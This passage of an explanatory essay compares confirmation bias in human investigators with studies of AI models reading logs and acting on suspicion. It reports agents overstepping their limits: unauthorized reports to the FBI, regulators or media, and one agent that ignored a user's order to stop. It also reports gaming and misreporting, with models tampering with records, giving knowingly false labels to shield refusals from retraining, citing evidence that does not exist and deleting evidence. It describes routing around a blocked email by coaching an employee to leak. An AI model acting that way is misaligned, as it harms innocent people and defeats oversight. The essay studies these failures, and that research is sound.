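The researchers could not observe beliefs directly, so they had GPT-4o read each stage of the text and estimate the probability it expressed. Its estimates agreed fairly well with those of two human raters. But essays often start tentatively and end firmly. If a model writes in that style, it will seem to grow more certain even if it would have given the same final answer at the start. The study also examined how models reason with information they already have, not how they respond to new evidence, which is the harder task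 for an investigator.

### Seeing the point and keeping the conclusion

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested whether language models give up a conclusion when a later fact overturns it. It used artificial reasoning problems that add new evidence at every turn. For example, a model might be told that Kitylus normally glow and that a certain object is a Kitylu, and conclude that the object glows. It is then told that this object is an exception. The words are invented, so the model can't answer from memory.

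After each new fact, the researchers asked the model whether the conclusion held. In the problems about general rules and their exceptions, they also asked whether the fact had strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or made no difference. For the turns where the model had just answered that the conclusion held, they compared its accuracy when the next fact supported the conclusion with its accuracy when the next fact defeated it.

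The study tested nine models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, four versions of Google's Gemma 4, two of Llama 3.1, and Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning. Most were far more accurate when the new fact agreed with their earlier conclusion. In the problems about rules and exceptions, GPT-5.1, run without extended reasoning, correctly dropped a conclusion that the new fact defeated only 3.5 percent of the time.

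GPT-5-mini correctly said 95.4 percent of the time that a defeating fact weakened the conclusion, but it gave the right answer about the conclusion itself on only 20.3 percent of those turns.

GPT-5-mini read the evidence correctly but did not act on it. This is a real failure, but not quite the same as that of Charman's police officers, whose suspicions correlated with how they read ambiguous evidence. The wording may partly explain this failure. In ordinary English, a fact can weaken a conclusion without overturning it, so a conclusion can be both "weakened" and "still true", though in these problems the fact did overturn it. The accuracy gap also has a simpler explanation than confirmation bias, because a model that just repeats its last answer will be right only when new facts agree with it.

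The results also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When they put the question about the fact's effect first, Gemma-4-31B recognised weakening facts 26 percent of the time, down from 97 percent. Another Gemma model, which had shown no gap between welcome and unwelcome facts, now showed a gap of 26 percentage points.

Turning on reasoning cut Qwen3-32B's gap on the problems about exceptions from 67 points to one. But reasoning does not reliably close the gap, since GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers and had a gap of 67 points. GPT-5-mini had almost no gap on a separate set of problems, about properties that members inherit from their categories, so its difficulty was with one kind of problem rather than with unwelcome evidence in general. Sadhu and colleagues did not test people on the same problems, so it is not known whether humans would do better.

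### Who writes in the record first

In DERELAB the earlier conclusion was the model's own, but in an investigation it often comes from a colleague, as it did for the second fingerprint examiner in the Mayfield case. *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated something similar in medicine, using GPT-4o for every role.

The invented patient was a child who suddenly developed severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. Doctors disagree about whether infections can cause this. The researchers told copies of the model to act as a paediatrician, a neurologist, a psychiatrist or a rheumatologist, and they all read and added to a shared medical record. The case ran through 16 appointments, with the three specialists in six different orders. The researchers repeatedly asked the paediatrician how far it accepted infection as the cause.

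The rheumatologist, which was the most open to the idea, influenced the paediatrician most when it saw the child early. Early notes in the record continued to shape later doctors' conclusions even when later evidence contradicted those notes. Hiding the notes reduced the effect, and is much the same remedy as withholding one examiner's conclusion from the next.

The simulation is weak evidence, though. It used one model and one imaginary case, and averaged only three runs for each order. Changing the order could also change the evidence, because a laboratory result entered the record only after a doctor requested the test. The researchers also wrote some of the stubbornness into the roles. The paediatrician's instructions, for instance, listed studies and guidelines that cast doubt on the infection theory.

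The form of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked the simulated paediatrician outright at the first appointment whether an infection was to blame, it gave a sceptical answer. When they asked it to list ten possible diagnoses first, it named a throat infection as its leading diagnosis, and by the third appointment it was diagnosing a syndrome of the disputed kind.

### Overreacting to new data

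The clearest contrary evidence comes from *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which models searched for the best protein, catalyst or recipe for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, the model chose a few experiments and then saw the results. The study tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7, which are newer than the models He and colleagues used.

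Akke and colleagues first corrected a flaw in the Martingale Score. Suppose a model is 60 percent sure of something and the judge misreads its text as 70. The next reading will probably be nearer 60, so the model will seem to have lowered a high estimate. Such errors push the slope below zero even for a perfectly rational reasoner. They cannot explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, and may have made them look smaller than they were.

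Even after the correction, the slopes in the biochemistry tasks were negative. The models shifted too far in response to each new batch of results, and furthest after the first, rather than becoming entrenched. This happened whether the prompt gave the real chemical names, replaced them with labels such as "ligand_1", or disguised the whole problem as a choice among cars, trees and animals.

Yet the same models mostly proposed experiments that closely resembled ones they had already seen, even though they mentioned exploring in 92 percent of their reasoning texts. When the researchers removed the list of past results from the prompt and let the model consult those results only through a statistical tool, it chose experiments whose outcomes were much less certain, but this did not reliably find better candidates.

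Tunnel vision and confirmation bias can occur separately, since these models search narrowly without becoming entrenched in their conclusions. A detective who behaved like them would change her mind with every new report but would only investigate people already in the file. Overreaction is also dangerous, because one striking piece of evidence could be enough to make her settle on a suspect.

Akke and colleagues suggest that models become more entrenched in their views when they have background knowledge but no new data, as in the study by He and colleagues, and overreact when they receive new data. This fits those two studies but not DERELAB, where models constantly received new facts and most kept their conclusions. The difference in tasks could also matter, because a DERELAB fact settles the question and calls for a plain answer, while an experimental result is one of many noisy measurements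 and only shifts a probability.

Reasoning mode alone nearly closed Qwen3-32B's gap on one of two problem sets, so results for GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 don't reliably predict how newer systems behave. An AI agent that diagnoses faults from logs has both background knowledge and a stream of new data, so it might make either error.

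## Inferring wrongdoing from logs and documents

The puzzles in these tests had right answers, and the models could mostly take the facts they received as true. But people rarely keep logs, emails and accounts to settle who did something wrong. A log might show that an employee's account copied 4,000 files to a portable drive at 11.40 at night, two weeks before she resigned. She could have been stealing them, but she could also have been making a backup that her manager had asked for in the corridor, or a colleague could have been using her password. The log would not include the conversation with her manager, so the innocent explanation could be true and still be missing from the records.

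Investigators also have far too much to read. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) collected almost 1.8 million log lines from three minutes of activity on a Windows test machine. Someone has to choose which lines matter, and a person or model that already has a theory may choose the ones that fit it.

Records can be wrong as well. Anand and colleagues also used logs from an exercise that DARPA, the US military's research agency, staged. The times in the official account of the attacks often differed from those in the logs by seconds, which can make an effect appear to come before its cause.

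### Missing money at the Post Office

The Post Office prosecutions in Britain show what can happen when investigators trust a faulty record. In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system that kept its branches' accounts. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to check that their cash and stock matched Horizon's figures. If they had less than Horizon showed, the Post Office treated the difference as a real loss and usually demanded that they repay it. It also brought its own prosecutions, charging many of them with theft, fraud or false accounting.

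In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create shortfalls where no money was missing. Fujitsu staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, so the subpostmaster was not the only person who could have changed the figures.

A shortfall is some evidence of theft, but its weight depends on how often honest branches have one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 10,000 subpostmasters steal in a given year, and that software faults and typing mistakes leave another 200 with shortfalls they cannot explain. A shortfall is then about 50 times as likely for a thief as for an honest subpostmaster, yet ten out of eleven people who have one are honest. An investigator who assumes the system is never wrong will think nearly everyone with a shortfall is a thief.

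Jo Hamilton ran a Post Office branch in a Hampshire village. According to the Court of Appeal's 2021 judgment in *Hamilton and others v Post Office Limited*, the Post Office's own investigator reported that he could find no evidence of theft. The Post Office still charged her with stealing about £36,000, and dropped that charge after she pleaded guilty to false accounting. She had signed accounts she knew did not balance. Many subpostmasters did this because they could not otherwise carry on trading, and it made them look as if they were covering something up. The Post Office had helped to produce the behaviour it then used as evidence, like the interrogators who made innocent suspects defensive.

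Many subpostmasters also remember being told that nobody else was having problems with Horizon. Anyone who believed that had little reason to suspect the software. A list of similar complaints from unconnected branches would have been good evidence that the software was faulty.

The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, mainly covers the harm to subpostmasters and compensation. It estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon evidence. It also finds that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office kept maintaining that Horizon's data was always accurate. Parliament overturned most of the convictions in 2024 without examining them individually, so a few of those people may have stolen money. Nobody can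 now say how many, partly because investigators often failed to establish whether any money was missing.

### One evidence file and 53 examiners

Even an accurate record leaves room for judgment. For *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics* (2021), Sunde and Dror gave 53 digital forensic examiners the same computer evidence file to analyse. Some received only basic information about the case. Others also read that the suspect had confessed, had a motive, or might have been framed.

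Examiners who had reason to think the suspect innocent reported the fewest traces of evidence, and those who knew of a motive reported the most. The context did not change what was on the disk, so it must have affected how the examiners searched or what they thought worth recording. Somewhat surprisingly, the motive had more effect than the confession. Perhaps a confession made a thorough search seem less necessary, but with only about 13 people in each group, the order of the groups could also be due to chance.

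Examiners given the same context also differed in what they observed, how they interpreted it and what they concluded. So keeping irrelevant information from examiners would remove only part of the problem. A court that hears from only one examiner will not learn what another would have found on the same disk.

### Agents that diagnose cloud faults

AI agents already read logs to find out why software has failed. The University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis* explains that a cloud service consists of many small programs that depend on one another, so symptoms may appear several programs away from the fault. The agent's problem is rather like a detective's, with many suspects and misleading clues.

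Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, tested six open models on 300 faults from two such systems. Each model received the alerts set off by a fault and had to rank the fault's three most likely causes. In one setting, the model received all the information at once and answered in a single pass. In another, it alternated between reasoning and looking things up with tools, and in a third, it wrote a plan and then carried it out. The researchers also varied the format of the data and withheld some types of it. This produced 48,000 runs, but because they reused the same 300 faults, they give much less information than 48,000 separate faults would.

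The best model, Qwen3-32B, named the right component and the right type of fault among its three guesses 36 percent of the time on the easier system, compared with 6 percent for random guesses. On the harder system, it did so 9 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for random guesses.

Riddell and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5, check 3,073 of the agents' written records for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. In one, which they call premature commitment or anchoring bias, the agent fixes on a single hypothesis early and doesn't list or explore other plausible ones. GPT-5 was told to flag an agent that considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives and went straight to a definite cause. The table shows how often it flagged this and four other failures that matter for accusations.

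| Failure | Single pass | Reasoning and tools in turn | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed prematurely to one hypothesis | 4% | 24% | 18% |
| Cited evidence that was not in the data | 52% | 44% | 45% |
| Relied on evidence too weak for the claim | 85% | 85% | 70% |
| Blamed the component that had reported the problem | 14% | 15% | 14% |
| Kept a claim that later evidence contradicted | 0.1% | 5% | 13% |

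The single-pass figure for premature commitment is low partly because GPT-5 was instructed to flag it only if the agent had had a chance to explore. Even when agents had tools, premature commitment was much less common than citing nonexistent evidence, which has no close parallel among the detectives' errors described earlier. Blaming the component that reported the problem, however, closely resembles blaming a subpostmaster because a shortfall appeared at her branch.

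When the agent committed prematurely, it was at least 45 percent less likely to identify the component, the type of fault, or both. The gap would probably be smaller if early commitment were usually a sensible shortcut, as Snook and Cullen argued it is for detectives.

But the study does not show that committing early caused the mistakes. Llama 3.2, the smallest model, was among the most prone to this failure and among the least accurate, so weak models may simply be prone to both early commitment and mistakes. Confusing alerts could also lead an agent to settle on the first explanation while making any explanation likely to be wrong. The definition is also a problem because it counts alternatives regardless of whether the evidence had already ruled them out.

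GPT-5 also saw the correct answers when it judged the reasoning. It was told to treat them only as context, but hindsight could still have affected its judgments, as it can with reviewers of failed police investigations. Two of the researchers checked 30 of the annotated records and agreed closely with GPT-5, though this does not rule out a bias that all three shared.

More data did not always help. When Riddell and colleagues removed the alerts about calls between services, the models' diagnoses often improved. The models had tended to focus on those calls and overlook other connections, such as which machine a program was running on.

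### False alarms about ordinary activity

Every case in that study contained a real fault, so an agent could blame the wrong component but could not report a fault where none existed. Anand and colleagues tested for false alarms. They combined logs of attacks with logs of harmless work, such as installing software or browsing the web, and split them into pieces of up to 400 lines. Five models assessed whether each piece contained an attack, and only verdicts of high suspicion counted as alarms. The table combines the results for the researchers' own logs and the DARPA logs.

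| Model | Harmless pieces flagged, out of 166 | Attacks noticed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 12 (7%) | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 15 (9%) | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24 (14%) | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 133 (80%) | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 134 (81%) | 10 |

The last column overstates how well the two Gemini models did. An attack counted as noticed if the model flagged any piece of the log that contained it. A model that flagged 80 percent of pieces at random would flag at least one of any five pieces more than 99.9 percent of the time, so noticing all ten attacks is little evidence of skill.

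GPT-5's alarms are more informative, but attacks are rare in practice. If one piece in 1,000 contained an attack and the model caught every one, a false-alarm rate of 9 percent would still produce about 90 false alarms for each real attack. The researchers chose five of the 15 harmless scenarios because an existing detector had wrongly flagged them, so ordinary logs might produce fewer false alarms.

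### How a script came to look like spyware

Nineteen of the false alarms, all in the DARPA logs, were each raised by at least four of the five models. Anand and colleagues read the models' stated reasons and found that in 18 of the 19 cases, several models had relied heavily on the names of files, programs or scheduled tasks.

One of these alarms concerned a script called invis.vbs. The log recorded that Explorer, the Windows desktop program, had started WScript, the standard Windows program for running scripts. WScript had then run invis.vbs and a file called login_keys_64bit.bat. Logs of this kind record which program ran which file, but not the instructions inside it, so the models had little evidence except the names.

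GPT-5 mini classified names like these as "non-standard" and treated them as a strong sign that something was capturing passwords or keystrokes. Gemini 2.5 Flash described the chain from Explorer to the two files as the core of the suspicious activity, and suggested that an intruder had broken in and was recording keystrokes or running hidden scripts.

The file names also have more ordinary explanations. Administrators often use a script to run another file without showing a command window, and "invis" would be a natural name for one. Entries in the Windows settings database are called "keys", so the second file might only have changed some login settings. Nobody can confirm this from the names alone, but the activity was labelled as harmless in DARPA's exercise.

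The chain of programs should have added almost nothing to the case, because Explorer and WScript would appear in the log whenever somebody started a script from the desktop. But once the script's name had made it look malicious, an ordinary way of starting it could look stealthy too, and the model could then cite both as evidence. This is a small version of the bias snowball, within a single answer. The models' reasons for 17 of the 19 shared false alarms included the order of events.

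In another case, a scheduled task called clear_logs ran a file named DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the task's name part of "the most damning evidence". The name is some evidence of an intrusion, because intruders delete logs to hide what they have done. Suppose such a task exists on 20 percent of the machines that intruders have entered, and on 1 percent of the others, where administrators use it to free up disk space. The likelihood ratio is then 20. If intruders have entered one machine in 1,000, finding the task raises the probability of an intrusion from 0.1 percent to about 2 percent, which is enough to justify reading the file but not accusing anyone.

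But both invis.vbs and DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat were stored under a folder called C:\ncr, a name that suggests whoever set up the computers had installed them. An investigator could have checked whether the same folder existed on every machine, or asked an administrator.

This analysis relies on the reasons the models wrote down, which may not be what produced their verdicts. A stronger test would be to give invis.vbs a neutral name, leave the rest of the log unchanged, and see whether the alarm disappears. The 19 shared alarms are also a small minority. Another 350 came from only one or two models each and may have had other causes.

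The models raised almost entirely different false alarms when the format of the log changed. For some scenarios, they received both the raw log and a shorter version that listed which program had acted on which file or connection. They raised 75 false alarms across the two formats, and only one appeared in both. The events were the same, so most of these alarms depended on the format. Sunde and Dror's examiners similarly disagreed about a single file, though the reasons may be quite different.

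### Questions that assume an attack

The person who asks a model to investigate can also introduce the suspicion. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) built a test from 229 questions about 25 security incidents and 135 separate alerts, some real and some false. They took the incidents from websites that train security analysts. An experienced professional noticed that many of the original questions gave away part of the answer.

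One question was "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" An IP address identifies a device on a network, and a port scan is a search for ways into a computer. The question assumes a scan took place, much as "Why did you push Linda into the wall?" assumes a push. The researchers changed it to ask whether there was any evidence of port scanning and, if so, which address was responsible. They also stopped telling the model how many suspicious addresses to find and removed hints about the tools an attacker had used.

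The new wording allows the model to answer "no" but still directs it to look for a port scan. A real analyst may not know whether to look for a port scan, a stolen password or nothing at all. All 25 incidents were also genuine attacks, so a model that always assumed an attack would rarely be wrong about whether one had happened. Only the alerts could be used to test whether a model infers attacks that did not happen.

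Jajodia and colleagues tested 11 models and found steady progress over 18 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did much better than earlier models, especially on the harder tasks, but still had a lot of room for improvement. The models in all three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current systems may make fewer mistakes or different ones.

### Ignorance or bias

A model that has never learned what is normal on a company's computers will treat many harmless events as suspicious, even if it weighs the evidence fairly. Anand and colleagues have some evidence that this explains part of the problem. They rewrote their instructions to the models to describe more precisely how attackers steal data and to rule out common harmless activity, such as creating temporary files. GPT-5 mini's score for detecting data theft, which combines the attacks it found with the accuracy of its alarms, rose from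 0.12 to 0.62 out of 1. Across the models, most gains of this kind came from fewer false alarms.

An error that disappears when someone explains what is normal looks more like ignorance than confirmation bias. But explaining what is normal is a less reliable remedy than that one result suggests, because the researchers had refined the instructions partly by looking at errors on their own test data. The new instructions also made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse at the basic task of telling whether a piece of log contained an attack.

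Some of the false alarms may not have been mistakes. Anand and colleagues thought that four of the 19 shared ones would be hard for anyone to judge without outside information. These involved actions such as switching off system integrity checks or changing Outlook's spam settings, which an intruder might do but an administrator might also do for a good reason. A model is right to flag such an action and ask about it, but the log alone is not enough evidence to report an attack.

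Researchers could separate bias from ignorance by giving a model the same log twice, once with a neutral introduction and once with a note that someone already suspects a particular employee. Missing knowledge would affect both answers equally, so any difference would have to come from the suspicion. Sunde and Dror used essentially this design with people. None of the three studies of models used it, although the cloud study records agents sticking to claims after contrary evidence arrived.

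None of the three is about crimes by named people, either. A server has no motive, and nobody is harmed if an agent briefly suspects one. The cloud agents also started from a known fault, whereas an investigator may first have to establish whether there was any wrongdoing, as the Post Office should have done. Even if an agent correctly found that an account ran a malicious script, that would not show who was using the account or whether that person knew what the script did.

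## When AI agents accuse or report

The models in those log studies only wrote a verdict, which a person could still check. An agent with an email account can send its suspicion to a regulator, a journalist or the police as part of the same task. Doing so without permission from the people it works for is unauthorized reporting.

### A $2 fee

One well-documented false accusation occurred in a simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. The agent ordered stock by email, and a second program did the physical work, such as filling the machine. The simulation charged a $2 operating fee every day. Over five runs per model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most on average, but in its shortest run, of about 18 simulated days, it tried to report a crime to the FBI.

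The trouble began when the agent told its assistant to restock the machine before the goods had arrived. The agent had received an email with the expected arrival date after placing the order, and models often treated goods as delivered on the morning of that date, although they could arrive later in the day. The assistant reported errors, which the agent attributed to a system failure.

The agent had also misread the rules. It thought the simulation would end early after ten days without sales, but the rule was ten days in a row of failing to pay the daily fee. It looked for a support team that did not exist, wrote to an imaginary executive team about imminent collapse, and announced that the business had closed. Then it noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account. It sent an email about "unauthorized" charges, and 48 messages later it addressed a report of automated theft to the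 FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

| What the agent concluded | What was really happening | How it could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| The stock had arrived, so the errors meant a system failure | The stock was still on its way | Wait for the email announcing the delivery, or look at the inventory again later |
| Ten days without sales would end the business | Only ten days of unpaid fees would end it | Reread the rule; with about $476 left, it could pay the fee for 238 more days |
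| Its announcement had closed the business | The simulation was running as before | See whether anyone had confirmed the closure |
| Somebody was stealing $2 a day | The machine had the same daily fee as always | Compare the charge with those of earlier days |

The fee would continue if the business was still open, so the charge was evidence that it had not closed. The agent kept believing that it had closed and explained the charge as a crime. Each mistaken conclusion became a premise for the next, much as in the bias snowball, except that one agent produced the whole chain. It later listed $24 as stolen and $476 as under attack. These add up to the $500 it started with, which suggests it had come to count every fee since the first day as theft.

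Other models made the same mistake about deliveries without accusing anyone. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after noticing that a delivery email was dated later than its failed attempt to restock.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, did accuse a supplier of taking its money and sending nothing. The supplier had sent the goods, but the model had checked its inventory only once, before they arrived. A later check would have shown them. The model wrote to the supplier every day, cut its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50.

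### The version on "60 Minutes"

The FBI story later reached American television in a "60 Minutes" interview, which Dataconomy's *Anthropic CEO warns rising AI autonomy poses critical risks* (2025) covered in mid-November. There the agent is called Claudius, also the name of the agent that runs real vending machines in Anthropic's offices. BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI* accordingly sets the story in the office shop.

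That is a mistake, because CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* reports that the episode happened in a simulation, before Claudius started work in the offices, and that the emails were never sent. The subject line, the description of the crime and the agent's refusal to continue match the Vending-Bench record word for word, so the two accounts describe the same run.

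The televised version starts with the ten days without sales and leaves out the mistake about the delivery. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, said on the programme that the agent "has a sense of moral responsibility". The full record supports a more ordinary explanation, that the agent lost track of an order and never checked.

### Prompts that urge bold action

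Nobody had asked the vending machine agent to look for crimes. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour in testing, showed that the model might report wrongdoing to the authorities if its instructions told it to take initiative. *How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) quotes the card's warning that such interventions could misfire if the agent had "incomplete or misleading information".

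The developer Theo Browne then built a test called SnitchBench to see whether other models would do the same. The agent serves as an auditing tool at a fictional drug company whose documents show that it is hiding patient deaths from regulators. In one version, the instructions tell the agent to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even when that conflicts with routine procedures. Given those instructions and an email tool, the models contacted the government in 77.8 percent of runs and the media in 18.9 percent. Claude Opus 4 and three other models, including one from Google and one from xAI, contacted the government in every run. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in just over a quarter of runs.

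Willison reran part of the test and thinks the instruction to act boldly explains the result. He may well be right, but he kept that instruction in all his runs, so they can't isolate its effect.

*AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) varied the instructions given to ten models, which were asked to summarise a user's documents in 303 invented scenarios. Some scenarios involved serious public harm, some involved broken workplace rules, and some concerned private matters such as job hunting. When told only to work according to their values, four models reported nothing and another four reported in a small share of scenarios. The researchers then had a separate model rewrite the instructions to encourage reporting. Nine of the ten models then reported in 75 to 97 percent of scenarios, including three that had reported nothing before.

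Even without instructions encouraging it to, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported in more than 90 percent of scenarios. In the private scenarios, it sent a report about the employee to a government recipient in 61 percent of runs and reported the employer for monitoring staff in 36 percent. Job hunting is not an offence, so an agent could get every fact right in these scenarios and still report somebody who had done nothing wrong.

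The documents an agent reads also affect how often it reports. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contacted the government in 80 percent of SnitchBench runs but in only 6 percent of Jeong and colleagues' own public-harm scenarios. It never did so when they used adapted emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. None of these rates by itself is a good estimate of how often an agent would report people in ordinary use.

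### Warnings from the user's own laptop

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July, simulates newer models at work. In one simulation, an agent runs on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his start-up. The company has about $217,000 in the bank, but Marcus wants to tell investors there is $180,000 to share out. Most of the difference is a $35,000 "consulting fee" he has paid himself.

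OpenAI's GPT-5.5 behaved very differently from run to run. In one run, it sent the notices and later removed the payment from the records when Marcus asked. In another, it refused to send them. In a third, it sent the notices, found stronger evidence of fraud, and passed details from Marcus's files to the lawyer handling the closure. Marcus told it to stop acting, but while he was away it warned investors not to rely on the notice. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 also messaged the victims from the laptop in some runs.

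Lynch and colleagues do not say how often models sent such warnings. They did count how often models tampered with the records, which ranged from none of 20 runs for some models to all 20 for DeepSeek V4.

They regard the warnings as a failure even though the fraud was real. A warning to investors cannot be undone, and refusing to help does far less damage if the agent is wrong about the user's guilt. Developers' published rules for these models also favour refusal. Suppose the board had approved the fee at a meeting whose minutes were not on the laptop. The agent would have seen many of the same files and sent Marcus's investors a false accusation from his own computer.

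In another simulation, Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, assisted a fictional team at Anthropic. The team was about to announce that safety testing showed a new model could withstand a known type of attack with as many as 150 examples in the prompt. Atlas found an older test in which the model had failed with 15 examples. It raised this with the team and then with the company's leadership, who replied that they had seen the files and were confident in the result.

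Atlas accepted that answer. Then the company released the model, the head of evaluations resigned, and the folder with the older test disappeared. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Atlas instead gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee and helped her word a question that she posted to researchers at other companies.

People resign and folders move for many reasons, so those two events added only modest evidence of a cover-up. The conflicting test gave Atlas a much better reason for concern, and the researchers had designed the scenario so that the concern was legitimate.

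The researchers also ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models, counting only runs in which the model itself sent confidential information outside without permission. This happened in 0 to 3 runs per model, or nine of 260 in total. A model with no disclosures in 20 runs could still have a true rate above 10 percent. The count excludes runs in which the model coached a person to disclose the information, because the researchers couldn't reliably score those automatically.

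Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (*‘This is AI out of control’*, 2026) that this was a loss of control even if the motives were ethical. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, cautioned that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. That possibility is a good reason not to treat the rates as forecasts, and Lynch and colleagues say they searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models. It counts less against the finding that such behaviour can occur, particularly because their script barred the simulated colleagues from suggesting a leak.

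The same research also found that models knowingly gave false verdicts. Claude models had to label transcripts in which another model had refused an order on ethical grounds. When told that the label "non-compliant" would be used to train away such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview wrongly labelled them "compliant" in 86 percent of cases. When told instead that the label "compliant" would be used this way, it did so in 17 percent. The models often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the order had been refused, so tunnel vision does not explain the false labels.

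### Agents that deleted the evidence

An agent can also fail by protecting the wrongdoer. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm and instructed them to obey the chief executive and protect profits. An employee writes that he has found fraud and plans to tell the federal authorities. The chief executive invites him to the basement. The employee then messages a colleague that he is trapped there and bleeding, and the chief executive tells the agent to delete everything the employee sent that day.

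Each model faced this scenario ten times. The agents deleted messages in 105 of the 160 runs, and in 85 of those they first reasoned openly about the fraud or the violence. In 39 runs they refused but did not seek help, and in 16 they tried to get help. GPT-5.2 accounted for ten of those 16. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had tried to alert the FBI to a $2 fee, refused all ten times but never sought help for the injured man.

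Most agents reported wrongdoing in SnitchBench, where they were told to follow their conscience, but most hid the evidence in Rivasseau's study, where they were told to obey the chief executive. The two studies used mostly different models, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. Still, the studies together are poor evidence that AI agents generally tend either to expose crime or to conceal it.

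### Tests with innocent people in them

SnitchBench, the summer simulations and the cover-up study all plant real wrongdoing in the documents, or in one case a legitimate safety concern. They therefore measure how willing an agent is to act, not how accurately it identifies wrongdoing. An agent that reported every company would get the same SnitchBench score as one that reported only the guilty ones. Like Rossmo and Pollock's study of failed investigations, these tests lack a comparison group.

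To measure accuracy, researchers need innocent cases that resemble guilty ones. Jeong and colleagues wrote 27 scenarios with nothing to report, each derived from one of their reportable scenarios. Under the instructions that encouraged reporting, most models reported none of these, and a few reported fewer than 10 percent. But the researchers had used these scenarios to tune the instructions, so the result may not hold for new cases. Even without that problem, a model that reported none of the 27 could have a false-alarm rate of around 10 percent.

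*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an agent on a balanced set of 60 fraudulent and legitimate cases. The agent started with a score from a conventional fraud classifier and could investigate further before giving its verdict. It was right in 39 cases, while following the classifier's score alone would have been right in 43. The four-case gap could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the extra investigation helped. The agent often wrote a coherent rationale even when it had changed a correct decision to a wrong one, so a reader could not have relied on the quality of the explanation to spot the mistakes.

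The most demanding test, *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026), simulates a food delivery company in New York with 81 million orders. It includes several kinds of fraud, such as couriers who steal orders and groups of fake accounts that collect discounts. Honest customers also share devices, addresses and payment cards about as often as real customers do, so a shared card is a clue to fraud but has many possible innocent explanations. The agents see only the company's records, not the simulator's record of who is guilty.

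Claude Opus 5.5 did best on the fraud tasks, averaging 66 points out of 100, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 48. These averages do not show how many of the lost points came from missing fraud and how many from accusing innocent people. Agents that ban accounts are scored on the fraud losses they prevent minus the revenue lost from customers they ban wrongly. This measure is sensible for a business, but it gives little weight to false accusations, since wrongly banning a customer who rarely orders costs the company almost nothing.

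The company in Argo-Bench also asks its agents to find fraud and act on it. None of these tests both includes innocent cases that look like wrongdoing and leaves the agent free to decide whether to contact the authorities. Estimating how often unauthorized reports are wrong would require a test with both features.

### A million reviews

Even an accurate agent will make many false reports if it reviews enough people, because fraud is rare. Suppose that agents review one million people's records and that one person in 1,000 has committed fraud. The agents detect 90 percent of the fraud and raise a false alarm about 1 percent of honest people, and they report everyone they suspect. (These numbers are invented.)

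| | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Committed fraud (1,000 people) | 900 | 100 |
| Honest (999,000 people) | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The authorities receive 10,890 reports, of which about 8 percent are correct. For half of the reports to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.09 percent.

One percent is also optimistic compared with the tests so far. The agent in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* was right in 65 percent of cases. If it was wrong equally often about fraudulent and legitimate cases, it would detect 65 percent of fraud and accuse 35 percent of honest people. Only about one in 540 of its reports on the same million people would be correct. Cases that reach an investigator are probably harder than average, so the agent might do better on a random sample of records, but it would have to do far better to reach one percent.

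Agents that report less often do less harm, but their reports aren't necessarily more reliable. Suppose the agents in the table sent only one in 20 of the reports they now send, chosen without regard to the strength of the evidence. About 500 honest people would face an accusation instead of 9,990, but the share of correct reports would still be only 8 percent. To raise that share, the agents would have to hold back mainly when the evidence is weak. The vending machine agent instead sent its accusation to the FBI without first comparing the $2 charge with the previous day's.

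## Safeguards for AI systems that look for wrongdoing

An AI agent that accuses an innocent person has reached a wrong conclusion and acted on it. Some safeguards are meant to improve the agent's inference, by controlling what it reads or making it argue the other side. Others restrict what it can do with a suspicion, whether or not the suspicion is right. The instructions and fine-tuning that helped models with Wason's number task were of the first kind, but that task didn't involve accusing anyone.

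### A lawyer for the defendant

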